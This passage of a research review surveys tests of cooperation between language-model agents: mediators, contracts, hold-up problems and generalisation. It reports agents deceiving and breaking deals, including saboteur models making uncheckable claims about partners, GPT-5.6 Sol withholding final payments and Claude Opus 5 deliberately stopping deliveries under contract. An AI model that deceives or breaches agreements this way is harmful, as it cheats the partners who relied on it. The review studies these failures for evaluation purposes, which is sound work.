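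The agents used the mediator for 57.8 per cent of trades and settled the rest directly. Ng and Shen recorded no defections between honest agents in the direct trades. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating. But these agents were already playing repeatedly, so direct reciprocity could have had the same effect.

Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed defectors with language-model saboteurs and tried six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The most damaging saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about a partner's motives that nobody could check. They also sent honest agents many tempting offers. Honest agents earned 13.3 per cent less than they had with the programmed defectors.

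This attack worked by reducing the agents' willingness to trade, which the mediator's rule does not protect. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs acted as extra trading partners, but with one run per version, chance could produce differences this large.

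### Mediators that talk

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of conversational mediators. One model searched the web for real disputes in eight areas, including healthcare, business and international relations, and another turned them into scenarios. Each scenario lists the topics in dispute, the options for each topic and how much each party cares about it.

Copies of DeepSeek V3.2 played the parties. Each party had private aims, a fallback if talks failed and an opening position on every topic. Yun and colleagues first ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in deadlock. They continued until they had 40 scenarios, five for each area.

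The mediator sees the background and the conversation but not the parties' private information. At every turn it decides whether to speak. Yun and colleagues ran each scenario under 15 conditions, which included more aggressive parties, a third party, a longer history, and different temperaments and cultural backgrounds. Running these with eight mediators produced 4,800 mediated conversations.

A judge model, also DeepSeek V3.2, rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. A program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. If *S* is the score at the end of a conversation, the main measure is

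consensus gain = 100 × (*S* with mediator − *S* without) / (1 − *S* without).

If the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap to 1, a gain of 33. Timeliness measures how soon a mediator speaks after agreement drops, and effectiveness is how much of the remaining gap closes in the five turns after it speaks.

| Mediator | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
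|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B responded fastest but achieved the smallest gains, because they spoke often but with little effect. Gains also varied by type of dispute, averaging 41.3 in commercial transactions and 16.6 in conflicts within organisations. The two proprietary mediators are small, cheap models, so the results do not show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

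Yun and colleagues' judge rates a topic only when the parties discuss it or change position on it, and otherwise keeps the last rating. Two experts rated 1,844 short exchanges, and the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' average. An earlier method, in which a model rates every topic at every turn, reached only 0.37.

The comparison with unmediated talks may overstate the mediator's effect. Yun and colleagues selected the unmodified scenarios because talks in them had deadlocked, then used those deadlocked conversations as the baseline. Some of these scenarios might have gone better on another attempt even without a mediator, and that improvement would be counted as the mediator's effect.

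The formula also becomes unstable when the parties nearly agree on their own. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 counts as a gain of −100. This may help explain why gains dropped by 13.8 to 66.8 points when the parties were accommodating, about as much as when they were competitive. Yun and colleagues interpret both drops as failures to adapt to the parties' strategies.

### Simulated legal disputes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher success rate in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They simulated 330 civil disputes from a database that China's Supreme People's Court released. The mediator reviews the facts, proposes a solution and discusses it with the parties for up to five rounds. Mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final solution. The parties also rate their own satisfaction, and a judge model rates how far they have converged.

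Chen and colleagues then gave all the parties in a dispute the same strategy. Consensus and satisfaction run from 0 to 100.

| Parties' strategy | Success rate | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 |

The 82 per cent figure is not comparable with the gains in SoCRATES, whose scenarios had all ended in deadlock without help. It also does not measure the mediator's contribution, because this comparison varied the parties' strategies and kept the mediator throughout. The competing parties, who put their own interests first, rarely settled, and they are the closest match to the self-interested players in CoopEval.

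Accommodating parties reached almost as much consensus as collaborating ones but were less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while giving up what they wanted. The satisfaction scores are the least reliable part of the evidence. The judge model's agreement with legal experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.36 for satisfaction and 0.52 for consensus. The experts' agreement with one another about satisfaction was only 0.34.

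Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, add a measure of how the parties' willingness to settle changes during the talks. They place each party in one of four ordered states of willingness and average the change from start to finish. Two mediators with equal success rates can then receive different scores if one moved the parties further towards settling. The measure still does not show what the parties gained from the settlement.

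### When agreement is not cooperation

Even if a judge measured consensus perfectly, its score would not show whether the parties had cooperated. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma could talk to a mediator, agree to cooperate and then both defect. They would have a perfect consensus score and get 1 point each.

In theory, self-interested agents should do this, because a mediator's advice doesn't change the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues' list of cooperation mechanisms excludes third parties that only recommend actions, for the same reason that it excludes cheap talk.

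Conversational mediators can still help with a different problem. In many negotiations, neither side will reveal enough to find a deal that both would prefer. A buyer, for example, hides an urgent deadline in case the seller raises the price. A trusted mediator can learn such facts from each side and suggest better terms, whereas a delegation mediator changes what a player gains by defecting.

To judge a deal, researchers have to calculate what each party receives. *SoCRATES* records how much each party cares about each topic, but its consensus score weights all topics equally. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which used 160 negotiation tasks between buyers and sellers without a mediator, shows that a high agreement rate does not guarantee good deals. The agents reached deals easily, but only 21.2 per cent of Claude's outcomes and 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's were close to efficient, meaning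 that neither side could gain much without a loss to the other. Only about 8 per cent of each model's outcomes were both efficient and fair.

Agents may also break a good deal, which a test that ends at the agreement would not detect. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of any model tested but defected on a cooperative partner in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods.

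### Measuring payoffs and compliance

Two studies from late 2026 come closer to a full test by making a mediator's proposal binding once both sides accept it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two self-interested agents trade two resources in 30 simulated markets. They either negotiate directly for up to eight turns or receive a proposal from a third copy of the same model, told to maximise their total gains. Each agent privately accepts or rejects the proposal.

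The outcome is the value of the trade, so no judge model has to interpret the conversation. When the mediator knew exactly what each agent valued, it came close to the maximum total gain. When it had little or only rough information, direct negotiation did better, because the agents could learn from each other's offers while the mediator could use only what it already knew. A mediator that could question both agents first might have done better.

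Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator that does ask questions, with 344 human participants. Pairs first negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. This protects the parties much like the rule that protects a lone delegator. The buyer can reveal an urgent deadline because the original price stands unless the buyer agrees to a change.

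Both sides accepted the new deal 87 per cent of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had overlooked. Participants with access to the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Acceptance is better evidence of mutual benefit than a judge's rating, since either person could refuse, but people may misjudge their own interests. The sale was also fictional, so nobody had to carry out the terms.

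Neither study tests whether self-interested agents keep a mediated deal that nobody enforces. A test could give each agent private values for several goods and tell it to maximise its own points. After the agents agreed on a deal, one would deliver the goods and the other would pay afterwards, so the second could gain by keeping the money.

Experiments should run the same trades under four conditions: direct negotiation, a conversational mediator whose proposals are not binding, the same mediator with accepted proposals enforced, and a delegation mediator that completes a trade only if both agents delegate. The first condition matters because, as *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) points out, little research has compared how model mediators, novice human mediators and no mediator affect joint gains in heated disputes. Giving the agents equal time to talk in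 the first three conditions would help separate the effect of mediation from that of extra discussion.

A program could then record how often the agents agreed, how much the agreed trade was worth, how they divided the gains, and whether they delivered and paid. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of advice, and comparing the second and third would show the added effect of enforcement. If advised agents made better deals but withheld payment as often as unadvised ones, the mediator would have improved their bargaining without making them more cooperative.

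## Contracts between agents, 2023 to 2026

Contracts scored highest in CoopEval, where a program made every payment the agents had agreed on. An agent that buys from another company's agent may have no such program. The seller can then deliver too little, or the buyer can withhold the last payment, so the result depends on whether the agents honour the deal.

### The choices in a contract test

Researchers must first decide what a contract covers. It can attach a payment to each action, like the 2-point payment for defecting in the earlier example, and leave the agents free to choose. Or it can commit an agent to an action, such as delivering goods in a given week.

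Contract terms can be written in code or in ordinary language. A program applies coded terms the same way every time, but the agents can agree only on things the code allows for. Ordinary language can cover almost anything, but another language model usually has to interpret it in these tests.

Researchers can write the contract themselves, fix its form and let the agents fill in a number, or have the agents negotiate everything. They also decide whose consent a contract needs. Most tests require every player to sign, because a contract that takes effect with a majority can bind a player who rejected it.

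Tests with enforced contracts measure different things from tests with unenforced ones, so a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. If a program carries out the terms, the agents cannot cheat, and their results depend on whether they can design, recognise and accept good terms. If nothing enforces the terms, the contract leaves the payoffs unchanged, and the test measures whether agents keep their word when breaking it would earn them more.

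### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

The first experiments borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers had let programs that learn by trial and error agree to binding transfers of reward. In the workshop paper *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) tried this with language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language, and a judging step assessed what they did afterwards.

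In one scenario, agents called Gizmo and Glitch could mine 12 pieces of iron and 6 diamonds. Each piece of iron was worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and each diamond was worth 5 to Glitch. Gizmo proposed to take the iron, leave the diamonds to Glitch and pay Glitch 10 emeralds. That would have left Gizmo with 38 and Glitch with 40. Glitch objected that Gizmo would end up with 48, without subtracting the payment, and asked for 14. Gizmo then offered 9, which would have given each of them 39. They settled on 11, which left Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41.

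In the first message, the agents found the most valuable way to divide the work. They spent the rest of the negotiation on how to share the gain, and the agent that made an arithmetic mistake got the larger share.

In another scenario, mushrooms grew back only if the players kept a river clear of slime. Agents produced more under a contract that gave each of them a permanent job than under one that made them swap jobs regularly. Yocum and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

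In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fixed the form of the contract for each game and had a randomly chosen GPT-4 agent propose only the size of the payment. If the agents accepted, code made the transfers at the end of the round. The paper says that acceptance had to be unanimous, but its sample prompt requires only a majority.

In their public-goods game, each agent could invest up to 100 tokens, and the pool grew by 20 per cent before the agents shared it equally. An agent that invested less than 100 owed the others a payment of θ for each token it held back. With *N* players, investing one more token costs 1, returns 1.2 / *N* and saves θ, so it pays if

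θ > 1 − 1.2 / *N*.

In a group of five, θ must be above 0.76.

| Game | Total reward without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 |
| Public-goods game | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest | 10.3 | 13.7 |

If every agent had invested fully in the public-goods game, the total would have been 100. The agents did so in 80 per cent of runs. In one of the remaining runs, an agent rejected every contract and contributed nothing, and the other agents copied it.

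In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. With a contract that charged agents for picking isolated apples, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. Agents did worse when Yan and colleagues also let them choose whom to contract with and for how long, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the models' strategic reasoning. They ran each version of Harvest only five times, with models that are now several generations old.

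### Proposing, voting and signing in CoopEval

In CoopEval's contract test, each agent proposes a contract that assigns a whole number to each action. A positive number is a payment that a player receives from the others for taking that action, and a negative number is a payment that the player makes to them. The agents then choose one contract by the same approval vote as in the mediation test, and it takes effect only if every player signs it. The agents then play the game once, and a program applies the payments to their points.

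One of the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues published contains a contract with +18 for one action and −3 for the other. If these are the numbers for cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, a player's points become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 21 |
| **Player defects** | −18 | 1 |

The payments cancel when both players do the same thing, and the incentive depends only on the gap between the two numbers. As in the earlier example, cooperating is the better choice if the gap is above 1. If the gap is exactly 1, the player is indifferent, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium but cooperating is not dominant. The gap of 21 in the example is far larger than necessary, which does no harm unless somebody defects.

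Other games need larger gaps. In the trust game, the trustee gains 10 points by keeping the proceeds, so a contract makes sharing worthwhile only if the gap is at least 10. In the traveller's dilemma, if both players choose 5, a bonus of 1 point for that choice is enough to stop them from undercutting each other. The bonus must be at least 3 to make 5 as good as any other number whatever the partner chooses.

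The agents' proposals reflect these differences. Of the contracts they proposed, 94 per cent in the public-goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation a dominant action, allowing for ties. The prisoner's dilemma figure was lower because Qwen3-30B's contracts made cooperation only an equilibrium. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts did the same in the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

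These success rates help explain why, in the public-goods game, contracts did so much better than mediation, where many of the proposed rules were faulty. A contract with a large enough gap works for any number of contributors.

The trust game was also the only game in which the agents often failed to find a contract that everyone approved of. Once a contract won the vote, all the agents usually signed it, and choosing an action was then the easiest step. One good proposal was often enough, because the vote let weaker models use a contract that a stronger one had designed.

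### Cooperation with an unequal result

A contract can produce cooperation but leave a signatory worse off. The table shows what each model earned in CoopEval's public-goods game with contracts.

| Model | Average points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.776 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.642 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.605 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.497 |
| GPT-4o | 1.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 |
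| *If all contribute* | 1.5 |
| *If none contribute* | 1 |

The overall average payoff was 1.438, so players contributed about 88 per cent of the time. Judged by the group's total payoff, the contracts worked very well, but Claude averaged less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while three of the other players averaged more than they would have earned if everyone had always contributed.

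If all three players in a match contribute, the payments cancel and each gets exactly 1.5 points, so the unequal scores must come from matches in which the players acted differently. When payments are large, one such match can greatly affect the scores. Under a contract with +18 for contributing and −3 for keeping the point, a lone free rider would finish with −19 points and the two contributors with 11.5 each.

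Claude could have lost points through a penalty like this one, or by contributing under a badly designed contract that rewarded free riders. Tewolde and colleagues write that Claude is sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and that the problem usually fades as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defect, become rarer. This favours the free-rider explanation.

Claude's average is too uncertain to show that Claude usually does badly, and a few matches may account for it. Two repeats averaging 1.47 each and one averaging −0.40 would produce the same average and standard error. But the result shows why researchers need to report each player's payoff as well as the total. It also suggests a simple safeguard of limiting payments to little more than the incentive requires.

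### Coded and natural-language contracts in a board game

In CoopEval, agents choose an action immediately after signing a contract. In longer dealings, one side often has to help first and wait for the other to return the favour. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into CT-Bench, a board game for two copies of the same model.

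The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board of tiles and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. Red has 14 red chips and Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal tiles, which are green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who does not scores nothing. The shortest route uses six of a player's 16 chips, so each can score 70, for a combined 140.

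Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards of three kinds. On 20, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version, players cannot swap chips directly, so one agrees to pay for some of the other's later moves, usually in return for the same favour. Nothing enforces these agreements. When payment was due, the six models failed to pay 32 per cent of the time on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because a player who has run out of chips cannot pay.

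Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, for up to eight turns, on top of these informal arrangements. They tested three types:

- In a coded tile contract, the players agree who will pay for which tiles. A judge model turns the agreement into structured data, and both players must accept the result. The program then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
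- In a natural-language tile contract, the players negotiate over the same things, but the only record is their conversation. The judge rereads it on every turn to decide whether it covers the proposed move.
- In a points contract, a player promises the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal. The program transfers them at the end.

Across all boards, players earned 0.77 of the maximum joint score without a contract and 0.89 with a coded tile contract. They also made 38 per cent fewer informal arrangements when they had the contract. The next table covers the boards where each player needed the other.

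| | No contract | Coded tile contract | Natural-language tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finished | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Informal arrangements proposed per game | – | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Informal arrangements accepted per game | – | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | – | 74% | 94% |

Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract at all. Both types of tile contract covered, on average, about 2.6 of the four tiles that the two players needed between them, which left a gap to fill with further trades. Players made only half as many of these trades with natural-language contracts.

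Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too heavily on their existing contract. When players refused a trade, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason, although it did not cover everything they needed.

How the terms were recorded may have contributed to this. A player with a coded contract can check a list of covered tiles and see that one on its route is missing, while a player with a natural-language contract has to work this out from a conversation that may include rejected offers. Wyse and colleagues could test this explanation by showing players the list while still having the judge enforce the contract from the conversation. If the players went back to trading, the lack of a list would be the cause, and the use of ordinary language would matter less.

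### Who gained from the contracts

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change Red's. Red was in the stronger position but rarely took advantage of it. Nearly half of the coded contracts on these boards committed both players to pay for the same number of tiles.

Red gives up 5 points for each chip it spends on Blue, while Blue gains at least 20 points by finishing, so a deal could easily benefit both. In a tile contract, however, Blue can repay Red only by covering blue tiles, which helps Red only if it saves Red's own chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out the contract and the new route together.

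Points contracts make repayment much simpler, because Blue can promise Red part of its score. They also produced the most unequal results. On 39 per cent of the boards where only Blue needed help (74 per cent for the two Qwen models), only one player was promised any points for the other's success. Red finished 7.4 points ahead on average when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but this is a correlation, so the tactic may not have caused the gain.

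The models accepted a contract 86 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most cautious, at 67 per cent, and it appealed to fairness in 74 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 39 per cent for the other models. A high acceptance rate is not necessarily good, because Red often signed contracts that brought it no benefit.

Most models played each board only once per contract type, and always against a copy of themselves, but the gain from coded contracts was consistent. On 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needed help, the coded tile contract had the highest or joint highest share of games in which both players finished. Play without a contract ranked first or joint first on six.

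### Contracts that nobody enforces

ContractSim, the test suite in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, does not enforce contracts. A customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language that sets prices, deliveries and payments. They then carry it out over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and deliveries can go missing, and only the caterer sees these problems. The agents cannot talk or renegotiate after signing.

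Judging such agents requires a standard of good conduct. Maximising profit will not do, because the most profitable course may be to take the money and deliver nothing. Following the contract at any cost will not do either, because a partner could exploit it. The paper defines three types of player:

- A rational complier earns as much as it can within the contract. It chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff among those that meet all the terms with at least 95 per cent probability. The remaining 5 per cent allows for bad luck.
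- A rational exploiter ignores the contract and does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game, it simply neither delivers nor pays.
- A rational conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops cooperating.

The conditional complier is the paper's standard for a trustworthy agent that can also protect itself. It resembles a player using the grim trigger strategy, with the contract defining what counts as a defection.

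Each of these strategies can run as a program, so every model faces the same partner. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles under 180 contracts that the researchers had prepared. Using prepared contracts separates how models keep a contract from how they negotiate one, much as Shi and colleagues assigned promises instead of letting models make their own. It also means that the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves.

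The models broke the contract without provocation in 16 to 90 per cent of games against a conditional complier, depending on the model and its role. The table shows the results for caterers.

| Caterer | Games with an unprovoked breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Conditional complier (program) | 2.8% | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |

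By breaching contracts, Claude and GPT earned about 10 per cent more profit than the program. Gemini breached less often than they did but also earned less than the program, so poor planning probably explains part of its result. In one game, Claude made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

The 90 per cent figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, the model that typically withheld the last payment. At that point, the customer is in the same position as a player in the final round of a repeated game. Sol kept to the contract in 83 per cent of its turns, which is consistent with a single breach near the end of most games. It finished with 366.1 points, compared with 343.8 for the program.

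Breaches remained common even when the chance of being able to meet all the terms rose from 55 to 95 per cent, so the contracts were not too difficult to keep. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 per cent of caterers'. A customer only has to decide to pay, while a caterer can accidentally breach a contract by ordering too few ingredients. In Shi and colleagues' one-shot games, by contrast, most models usually broke promises without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so.

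The prompt told the models to maximise their own utility, so their breaches, like defection in one-shot games, do not show that they cannot cooperate.

The researchers tested this by adding passages to the prompt. One prohibited breaking the contract first, and another told the agent that it would deal with its partner again. With these additions, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. The lowest figure matches the breach rate of the program playing the caterer, which fell short only through bad luck.

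Compliance reduced the models' earnings. When the prompt included both passages, customers earned about as much as the complying program, so they lost only what they had gained by cheating. Caterers earned much less than the program, because keeping the contract still required buying the right ingredients at the right time, and the models did this less efficiently. The models' owners would therefore have a reason to leave the passages out, so the paper argues that trustworthy trade will need real consequences for a breach.

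The models were better at responding to exploitation. When a partner broke the contract immediately, they retaliated in at least 89.5 per cent of the games where they had reason to. In the caterer role, Claude was the slowest to react and lost an average of 19.6 points before it stopped producing.

ContractSim tests negotiation separately, scoring each contract as if both sides would keep it. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. Most of the problems came from uncertainty. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models never added clauses for spoilage or missing deliveries unless the prompt suggested them. Automatic enforcement would not have helped in these cases, because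 it would have held the losing side to a bad deal.

### Enforced terms with a gap

Even a contract that everyone obeys can fail if it leaves an important decision open. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what economists call the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but makes it useless to anyone else. If the seller adapts it, the two have an extra $4,000 to share after the cost.

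Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt. A seller who adapts has already spent the $8,000 by then. If the buyer offers $1,000, the seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so the seller accepts. A seller who foresees this will not adapt.

An option contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer the right to buy at $15,000 and ruling out a sale at any other price. The buyer will use this right only if the product is worth more than $15,000, so the seller has to adapt to make a sale and earns $7,000 after costs. But if the buyer can ignore the option and make a new offer, the buyer can again offer $1,000. In theory, this renegotiable option protects the seller no better than no contract.

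People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues compared their agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the participants in a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011). They told each agent to maximise its side's profit. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller adapted.

| Terms | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
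| Fixed price of $15,000, whatever the seller does | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |

A seller would receive the fixed price even if it didn't adapt, and the buyer would then pay $15,000 for a product worth $10,000. Every buyer agent identified this problem and refused to sign.

The renegotiable option contract helped people but not the agents. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a price in a contract shapes what people feel entitled to, even when it isn't binding. A seller may then reject an insulting offer, and a buyer who expects this will offer more. Yao and colleagues tested for this effect by telling 768 seller agents that they had already adapted and then making them a low offer, which all of them accepted.

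Buyer agents starting from a fresh conversation never offered more than $1,000 for the adapted product. Some Claude buyers offered more when they continued their own earlier conversation. Without a contract, 11 of 64 offered at least the cost of adapting, and under the renegotiable option 3 of 64 did. The average offer was still far too low to make adapting worthwhile.

The hold-up problem is well known, so these agents may have been repeating a textbook answer. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the option price so that adapting would lower the seller's profit even without renegotiation. Only one of the 185 sellers who reached that decision adapted. The results also held when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, described the deal in everyday business language or omitted the statement that it was a single transaction. Across all versions in which the theory predicts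 no investment because the buyer can set the price, 2 of 5,194 sellers adapted.

The agents were therefore very good at valuing the terms they were given. The study did not ask them to write better terms, and they could not exchange messages or haggle, since renegotiation consisted of one final offer. A seller that could ask for a deposit before adapting might have avoided the problem.

A contract can even prevent an investment that the seller would have made without it. In another version, the seller named the final price. Without a contract, every seller adapted the product and charged about $22,000, which left about $14,000 after costs. With the renegotiable option, the buyer could insist on paying $15,000 for an adapted product, which left the seller only $7,000 after costs. Selling the ordinary product for nearly $10,000 was more profitable, so no seller adapted it, and the buyer and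 seller together were $4,000 worse off than without a contract.

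## Whether the results hold with new partners, new settings and newer models

A cooperation score comes from particular models and partners playing under one set of rules. An agent on an open platform will meet strangers in situations that nobody describes to it as a game, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Researchers have varied all of these conditions, and the scores have often changed a lot.

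### Unfamiliar partners in everyday situations

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested agents with partners and situations that their designers had never seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The teams therefore competed only on the program around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or reorganise what the model read.

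The agents acted in stories told in ordinary language. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them strike, everyone gets higher pay, but those who keep working still earn wages in the meantime. In the others, merchants haggle over prices, friends choose a pub, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A game master turned the agents' intended actions into events and calculated the scores.

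Teams practised on public scenarios. For the final test, the organisers changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could still cooperate when the group included a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out the group's customs.

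The average score in the contest was 0.426, on a scale from the worst possible result in each scenario (0) to the best (1). CoopEval's scale starts at mutual defection instead, so its scores can't be compared with the contest's. On the contest's scale, players in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma would score 0.33 if both defected and 0.67 if both cooperated. The organisers' baseline agent is a more useful comparison, and only five entries clearly beat it.

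Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it required. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill groups need to cope with free riders. The logs also showed agents losing track of the task, choosing selfishly and departing from the strategy in their own code.

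Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios. Gemma also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. The contest used one small model from 2024 and 14 final scenarios, so it provides little evidence about what current models can do. But the drop from practice to test is a reason for caution about scores from any game that designers could practice on beforehand.

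### Recovery after a disruption

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups could keep a shared resource going when something went wrong. Players picked apples from six trees. How fast the apples grew back depended on how many remained, and a tree disappeared for good when somebody took its last apple. A programmed player harvested without restraint throughout. One to three times per game, the program also removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

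The resilience score compares a disrupted game with an undisturbed baseline, and a score of 1 means the group did as well as in the baseline. It combines the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players ate and how long they waited between apples. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the four is low.

People scored consistently higher than GPT-4 agents. Without communication, the agents' scores fell sharply as the shocks became more severe. Communication helped the agents, though not enough to match people, and they still tended to strip the trees by the end. In a version four times as long, with slower regrowth, groups of people kept about 60 per cent of the trees. Neither people nor agents sent many messages proposing joint strategies or making agreements.

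The score reflects a group's general performance as well as its recovery from shocks. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used one baseline for every group, because a group that did badly even without shocks could otherwise score well by continuing to do badly. But with a shared baseline, a group that always leaves more apples on the trees scores higher even if it recovers no better. People also saw the game on a screen, while GPT-4 read a summary of a text map, so part of the gap between them may come from perception. The study tested only GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

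### Differences between providers and generations

Affonso's April 2026 study, which supplied some of the repeated-game results above, covered 25 models and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination. The models had similar coordination scores, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent of the mean, and reasoned a similar number of steps ahead, with a standard deviation of 11 per cent of the mean. They differed much more in cooperation, where the highest rate was 48 times the lowest. A model's provider predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

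A provider's models did not stay the same, however. The table follows three product lines.

| Product line | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI nano | – | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

GPT-5 Mini was far less cooperative than GPT-4o Mini, but the newer version of Gemini Flash was more cooperative than the older one.

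Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. Affonso found that the larger Claude models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time and the two Claude Haiku models about 39 per cent. But the Haiku models were the only ones of these to play other language models, many of which rarely cooperated. A model that copies its partner would cooperate less with such partners, even if it had the same disposition as the larger models. The same problem affects the apparent recovery of OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

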